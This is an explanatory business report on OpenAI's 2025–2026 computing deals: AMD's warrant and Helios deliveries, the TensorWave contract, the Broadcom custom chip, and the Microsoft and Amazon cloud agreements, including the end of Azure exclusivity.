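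Hu had promised in 2025 that the OpenAI deal would add strongly to AMD's adjusted earnings per share, which exclude the warrant charge. In the third quarter, AMD earned $2.09 a share on the adjusted measure and $1.46 under standard accounting rules, and the warrant charge came to 66 cents a share. The deal could therefore add strongly to adjusted earnings, as Hu promised, while adding much less to earnings under standard rules. Once OpenAI turns the warrant into shares, though, AMD's profit will be divided among more shares under both measures.

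### AMD's first deliveries

AMD sells the new chips in a rack called Helios, which links many processors so they can work on one model together. The racks were in full production by July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). AMD shipped the MI455X, a chip in the MI450 series, in volume during the third quarter. Su said in November that OpenAI was among the customers that had quickly brought their first racks online.

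AMD therefore met the announced start date, but OpenAI gets no shares until the first gigawatt is finished. According to AMD's quarterly filing, none had vested by September 26, 2026. The company expects to say more in 2027 about when the new shares might start to dilute existing holdings, which suggests that it expected OpenAI to earn few, if any, before then.

AMD's forecast also makes a full gigawatt by the end of 2026 look unlikely. The company expected revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $13.4 billion in the third. Even if the whole increase came from Helios racks, at the low price of $10 billion per gigawatt, it would represent only about 0.36 gigawatts, and at least five large customers are sharing those racks.

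Deliveries should speed up after that. AMD's customers planned to install roughly 3 gigawatts in 2027. When an analyst asked whether they would have the money and land for it, Su said AMD had planned the increase with them and knew which data centers the processors were going to. She didn't say how much of the 3 gigawatts was for OpenAI. If OpenAI took a third, it would add a gigawatt a year, and at that rate it would reach six gigawatts in about 2032.

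### The TensorWave contract

Some of the AMD chips will belong to other companies, which will rent them to OpenAI. One is TensorWave, the Las Vegas cloud company that uses only AMD hardware and signed the 457-megawatt contract in November 2026. The chips will be MI455X processors in Helios racks at several American sites, and no other customer will use them. TensorWave expects to open the first part in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. The companies haven't disclosed the price or the locations.

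TensorWave's contract with OpenAI probably counts toward the 6 gigawatts. *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026) places it under OpenAI's existing partnership with AMD and calls TensorWave the first specialist AI cloud company the partners have named as a provider. Uday Ruddarraju, who runs computing at OpenAI, said the agreement would "advance our previously announced partnership with AMD".

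However, neither Ruddarraju nor AMD said that the 457 megawatts would help OpenAI earn its shares. The warrant depends on purchases, and TensorWave is buying these chips. It would be strange for AMD to exclude these purchases, since OpenAI rents so much of its computing power and AMD gets paid either way.

If they do count, TensorWave will provide less than 8 percent of the 6 gigawatts, or almost half of the first gigawatt, and OpenAI would need the other 543 megawatts from other sites. AMD's venture arm has also invested in TensorWave, so AMD owns part of the company that is buying AMD chips for OpenAI. OpenAI may also come to own part of AMD.

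### Why OpenAI wanted its own chip

A graphics processor has to handle many kinds of work for thousands of customers. OpenAI knows which calculations its models perform most often, how much memory they need and where they wait for data. A chip designed around those needs can leave out circuits OpenAI wouldn't use and use the space and power for the ones it would. Brockman gave this reason when OpenAI announced the Broadcom deal, saying the company could build what it had learned from its models into the hardware.

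Cost is probably as important. The price of an Nvidia processor includes a large profit for Nvidia. A company that designs its own chip has to pay engineers long before the first one works, but each chip can then cost less.

If a custom chip cost $1 billion to design and saved OpenAI $5,000 per chip, the company would break even after 200,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts each, including their share of networking and cooling, those chips would use 0.4 gigawatts. These figures are invented, but they show why a custom chip makes little sense for a small buyer but good sense for one that wants 10 gigawatts. Even a chip that OpenAI used sparingly would help it bargain with Nvidia and AMD.

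By designing its own chips, OpenAI takes on risks that a chipmaker would normally carry. Designing a chip takes years, so the engineers have to guess what kind of model the company will be running when the chip arrives. If they guess wrong, OpenAI can't easily sell the chips to somebody else. OpenAI also has to write much of the software the chips need, while Nvidia's customers get software that programmers have been improving for almost 20 years.

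### What Broadcom agreed to do

OpenAI designs the accelerator and the system around it. Broadcom helps develop and deploy them and will supply the networking equipment. In custom chip projects, a partner in Broadcom's role usually turns the customer's design into a physical layout, adds the circuits that move data on and off the chip, and arranges for a contract manufacturer to make it.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips need fast connections. Links inside a rack let dozens of accelerators work almost like a single machine, which engineers call scaling up. Other links join the racks into a cluster, which they call scaling out. OpenAI and Broadcom chose Ethernet, the open standard used in most office and data-center networks, for both, while Nvidia uses its own technology inside the rack. An open standard should make it easier for OpenAI to change suppliers later, although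 Broadcom provides the equipment for now.

OpenAI and Broadcom already had long-standing agreements to develop and supply the accelerators (OpenAI, 2025), so the deal for the chip itself was less preliminary than "term sheet" suggests. The term sheet covered putting racks of the accelerators into data centers, which Broadcom was due to start in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029.

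OpenAI and Broadcom announced no investment or warrant and didn't disclose a price. Broadcom probably had less need than AMD to offer shares. AMD was trying to win a customer that could have bought more from Nvidia instead. By October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom had already been working on the chip for about 18 months, and switching partners would have been slow and expensive for OpenAI.

OpenAI is also the only customer for the chip, so Broadcom would have no other buyer if OpenAI took fewer than expected. AMD can offer any MI455X processors that OpenAI doesn't take to Meta or Microsoft. Broadcom therefore has good reason to wait for binding orders before it pays for a large production run.

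### The people behind the Broadcom deal

Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, and Charlie Kawwas, the president of its chip business, gave statements for the announcement, as did Sam Altman and Brockman. The four also recorded an episode of OpenAI's podcast together. These appearances don't show which of them negotiated the deal, and no participant has given an account of the talks comparable to Su's. When Peter Hoeschele, then the head of Stargate, described Brockman's work with chip executives, he named Su and Jensen Huang but not Tan.

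Richard Ho led OpenAI's hardware team when the companies announced the deal. He had previously worked on Google's AI chips, the best-known example of a large technology company designing its own. He worked on the engineering and isn't among the people reported to have negotiated the commercial terms.

### Timing and the state of the chip

Tan tempered the announcement on Broadcom's earnings call in December 2025, telling investors not to expect much from the OpenAI deal in 2026 and placing most of it in 2027 through 2029. He described it as an agreement about where the two companies were heading, which is a weaker commitment than an order. In March 2026, he said he expected OpenAI to deploy more than a gigawatt of its first chip in 2027.

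This is consistent with the original schedule, because a few racks in late 2026 would count as a start. But if OpenAI installs 1 gigawatt in 2027, it has to add 9 more in the following two years, or 4.5 gigawatts a year. That yearly addition is more than twice the 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity OpenAI had from all suppliers at the end of 2025, and one and a half times what all of AMD's customers planned to install in 2027.

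The most recent sign of progress on the Broadcom racks came in November 2026, when Su told analysts that OpenAI had chosen AMD's EPYC server processors for its first custom accelerator systems. An accelerator needs an ordinary processor to start programs and feed it data. OpenAI's choice means that the design of the whole machine was well advanced, and that AMD will earn some money from its competitor's racks too. But a company picks this processor before it builds in volume, so the choice doesn't show that OpenAI had any of the racks running.

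## How did the Microsoft and Amazon deals change where OpenAI rents computing power?

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019 until January 2025, and for most of 2025 it still had first claim on any new business. On October 28, 2025, it gave up that claim, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Six days later, OpenAI announced its $38 billion contract with AWS. OpenAI and Amazon expanded that contract by $100 billion in February 2026, when Amazon also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. In April, Microsoft gave up its remaining exclusive rights to OpenAI's products.

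### Microsoft's first claim

OpenAI first used Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Court documents examined by GeekWire show that in 2016 AWS was supplying it with $50 million of computing for $10 million. That contract was about to expire, and Altman negotiated $50 million of donated computing from Microsoft instead. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and obtained the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

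In January 2025, when Stargate launched, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, meaning that OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business first. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training (Microsoft, 2025).

Suppose Oracle had then offered OpenAI a gigawatt for $12 billion a year. Under a typical right of first refusal, OpenAI would have to show Microsoft the terms before accepting. If Microsoft matched them, it would get the contract. Otherwise, OpenAI could sign with Oracle.

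OpenAI gets its gigawatt whether or not Microsoft matches a rival's offer, but the arrangement discourages other bidders. Oracle might spend months finding a site and power and working out a price, then lose the business to Microsoft at that price. The companies didn't publish how long Microsoft had to decide or how closely it had to match an offer.

Despite Microsoft's right, OpenAI was also using Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave by July 2025. But GeekWire suggests that the right was one reason Amazon and OpenAI, which had signed a confidentiality agreement in May 2023, took so long to reach a deal.

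### The October 2025 terms

The new agreement ended Microsoft's right of first refusal. OpenAI (2025) described the $250 billion in Azure purchases as "incremental", meaning that they came on top of earlier commitments. Neither company said how many years the purchases would cover.

OpenAI sells access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model and receive answers. API products had to stay on Azure, except those for US national security customers, but OpenAI could run its other products, including ChatGPT, on any cloud. The API restriction would last until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its contract defined as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that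 the restriction could also end in 2030.

The API rule limited OpenAI's choice of computing supplier as well as its sales. As long as OpenAI had to serve API customers from Azure, it needed enough Azure capacity for all of them, even if another cloud was cheaper.

The same agreement let OpenAI turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which can issue ordinary shares. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controlled the new company, and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of it, a stake worth about $135 billion.

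Microsoft probably lost little by giving up the right of first refusal. Axios pointed out that OpenAI's plans far exceeded what Microsoft would want to fund from its own balance sheet, which made the right to match other offers less valuable to it. In return, Microsoft got a very large order. It had reported $392 billion of signed business still to be delivered, excluding that order, and three months later it reported $625 billion. The size and timing of the increase suggest that most of it was OpenAI's order and that Microsoft regarded the order as binding.

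### Who negotiated with Microsoft

Reports connect Altman and Nadella most directly with the terms. The two discussed Microsoft's access to future models at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, in July 2025, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing*. According to Fortune (2025), the talks lasted nearly a year and reportedly caused significant tension.

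Microsoft had a strong bargaining position because OpenAI couldn't restructure without its approval, and a large SoftBank investment depended on the restructuring closing by the end of the year. OpenAI may therefore have placed the Azure order partly to get Microsoft's consent. The two companies signed a memorandum of understanding on September 11 that gave them 45 days to settle the final terms, and they closed the deal 47 days after signing it.

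Both sides hired banks, unlike in OpenAI's talks with Nvidia. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, later testified about the company's approval rights, but the testimony doesn't establish that Wetter negotiated the deal. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, presented the deal to investors the next day. Neither Hood nor Sarah Friar is reported to have taken part in the negotiations.

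### The first AWS contract

The Nvidia processors in the AWS contract come from the GB200 and GB300 series, the generation before Vera Rubin. AWS links them on one network so that OpenAI can use them to train models or run ChatGPT. OpenAI can also add tens of millions of ordinary processors, which AI agents need when they operate other software. OpenAI started using AWS immediately and said the companies aimed to have all the capacity in place before the end of 2026, with room to expand afterward.

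The $38 billion AWS contract averages about $5.4 billion a year over seven years. At roughly $10 billion a year per gigawatt, that would pay for about half a gigawatt, before accounting for electricity and Amazon's profit. If the $250 billion Azure commitment also lasted seven years, it would average almost $36 billion a year, more than six times as much. The AWS contract was therefore a small addition to OpenAI's supply, though Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025) describes the $38 billion as a minimum.

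Reports don't name the people who negotiated the Amazon deal. The announcement quoted Altman and Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS. UNN's summary of a Financial Times report on OpenAI's small dealmaking team covers the deals with Nvidia, Oracle, AMD and Broadcom but doesn't mention Amazon.

### Renting compared with buying

A company that buys chips has to pay for them and for the space to house them before they bring in revenue. With a cloud contract, the provider pays those upfront costs. In the three months before the October deal, Microsoft (2025) recorded $34.9 billion of capital spending, nearly the value of OpenAI's seven-year AWS contract. About half went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and the rest on assets such as data center sites that should last 15 years or more.

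Rent includes the provider's profit, but it can still be cheaper than buying for a customer with weak credit. For example, if a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $50 billion and lasts five years, OpenAI would repay about $12.9 billion a year if it borrowed the whole amount at 9 percent interest. A cloud company that could borrow at 5 percent would repay about $11.5 billion a year, so it could add a 10 percent profit and charge $12.7 billion, which is less than OpenAI's loan payments. At a 30 percent profit, the rent would be $15 billion and buying would be cheaper. The interest rates and profits are invented, and the sums leave out electricity and staff.

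Renting is usually faster because the provider already has buildings, power and technicians. OpenAI could use AWS immediately, while the first hardware from its three chip deals was almost a year away. But cloud providers can also run short of capacity. Hood said in October 2025 that demand for Azure had again exceeded supply, even though Microsoft was planning to increase its AI capacity by more than 80 percent that year.

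When better chips come out, the hardware a company owns loses value. A company that rents avoids that loss only if it can leave its contract or switch to newer chips, and it is unclear whether OpenAI can. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), the public documents don't show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its computing contracts. Anthropic's share-sale filings show that its deals with Amazon, Microsoft and Google include minimum payments that it owes whether or not it uses the computers. If OpenAI accepted similar terms, it would have to pay for capacity it didn't need.

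Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion in unpaid bills on June 30, 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). Nadella addresses this kind of risk by building data centers that can do many kinds of work, so that Microsoft can move the machines to other customers or use them itself.

### Amazon's investment and its own chips

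In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion with AWS over eight years, which brought the total to $138 billion. The contract includes about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, the AI chips Amazon designed as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's. OpenAI will use Trainium3 and Trainium4, which Amazon expected to begin delivering in 2027.

If the whole $100 billion pays for those 2 gigawatts, the price is $50 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's executives had estimated that just building a gigawatt would cost the same amount, but the AWS price should also cover years of electricity, maintenance and Amazon's profit, so Trainium looks cheaper per gigawatt. It might not be cheaper per calculation, because that also depends on how much computing each chip does with its power.

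The same partnership included a $50 billion investment by Amazon in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by the end of March and the other $35 billion later. Amazon could buy the remaining shares whenever it wanted, but it would have to buy them if OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public or if a milestone that the companies blacked out in the filing was met. That obligation would end after 2028, or earlier if the companies ended a separate collaboration agreement, which they haven't published.

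By early August 2026 Amazon had paid its full $50 billion investment in OpenAI, including $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after June, according to Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*. OpenAI hadn't gone public, and PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* relays a report that Amazon didn't explain the final payment. The payments don't show that OpenAI had reached the secret milestone, because Amazon was free to pay early. The milestone would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, so two payments in different quarters fit a voluntary purchase better, unless those five days straddled the end of June.

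Amazon's investment in OpenAI invites the same charge of circular financing as Nvidia's. The two AWS contracts average about $17.9 billion a year, so Amazon's $50 billion could cover almost three years of bills, but OpenAI has to find the remaining $88 billion of the contracts' cost elsewhere. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, explained the investment by telling CNBC that OpenAI would be "one of the very big winners" in the long term, as quoted by Amazon.

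Jassy also said he and Altman had been talking "for a while". That is the best evidence of who arranged the February deal, but it doesn't show which of them settled the computing terms. Reports don't describe any role for Friar or Garman in the negotiations.

### The end of Azure's exclusive rights

The February deal with Amazon tested the limits of the rights Microsoft had kept. Azure still had exclusive rights to "stateless" API requests, in which a program sends a question, gets an answer and the exchange ends. But Amazon and OpenAI were building a "stateful" service for AWS customers, which would remember earlier work and let an AI agent continue a task over time. AWS would also be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's product for managing teams of agents, though Frontier would still run on Azure.

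Microsoft and OpenAI said publicly that their agreements had always allowed for such partnerships. But the distinction between a stateful service and separate requests to a model was easy to dispute, since the service may send many such requests while it works. The Financial Times reported in March that Microsoft was considering legal action over the Amazon deal, according to EcomCrew's *Microsoft Drops Exclusive Rights to OpenAI, Clearing Path for Amazon and Google*.

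The companies settled the matter on April 27, 2026. OpenAI may now offer all its products on any cloud, but it will release them on Azure first unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what they need. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to other companies too.

Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from OpenAI products (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed total limit, and reaching AGI will no longer end the payments. The announcement doesn't mention any change to the $250 billion Azure commitment or name the negotiators.

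AWS said the next day that it would sell OpenAI's models. Garman told Bloomberg Television that customers had been asking for them "for a really long time" (Bloomberg, *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity*, 2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company, saw the April agreement as approval for what OpenAI was already doing with AWS and Google Cloud. That is a fair reading of the deals OpenAI had already signed, but the agreement also removed the need to keep enough Azure capacity for every API customer, so OpenAI could run more of its API work on Trainium or other rented chips.

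### The split between providers

By November 2026 OpenAI had signed $730.4 billion of computing contracts, by AIStockWire's count. The total is consistent with this division:

| Provider | Signed contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | 41% |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | 34% |
| AWS | $138 billion | 19% |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | 6% |

These are the full values of contracts that run for different periods, so they don't show how much OpenAI spends with each provider now. They also appear to leave out its Google Cloud deal.

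Microsoft probably accounts for a larger share of OpenAI's current computing spending than of its computing contracts. Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter ending September 30, 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That is about as much as OpenAI's own revenue that quarter. Some of the $10 billion is probably revenue-share payments, which Microsoft included in its figure for the previous fiscal year, so OpenAI's bill for Azure alone would be lower.
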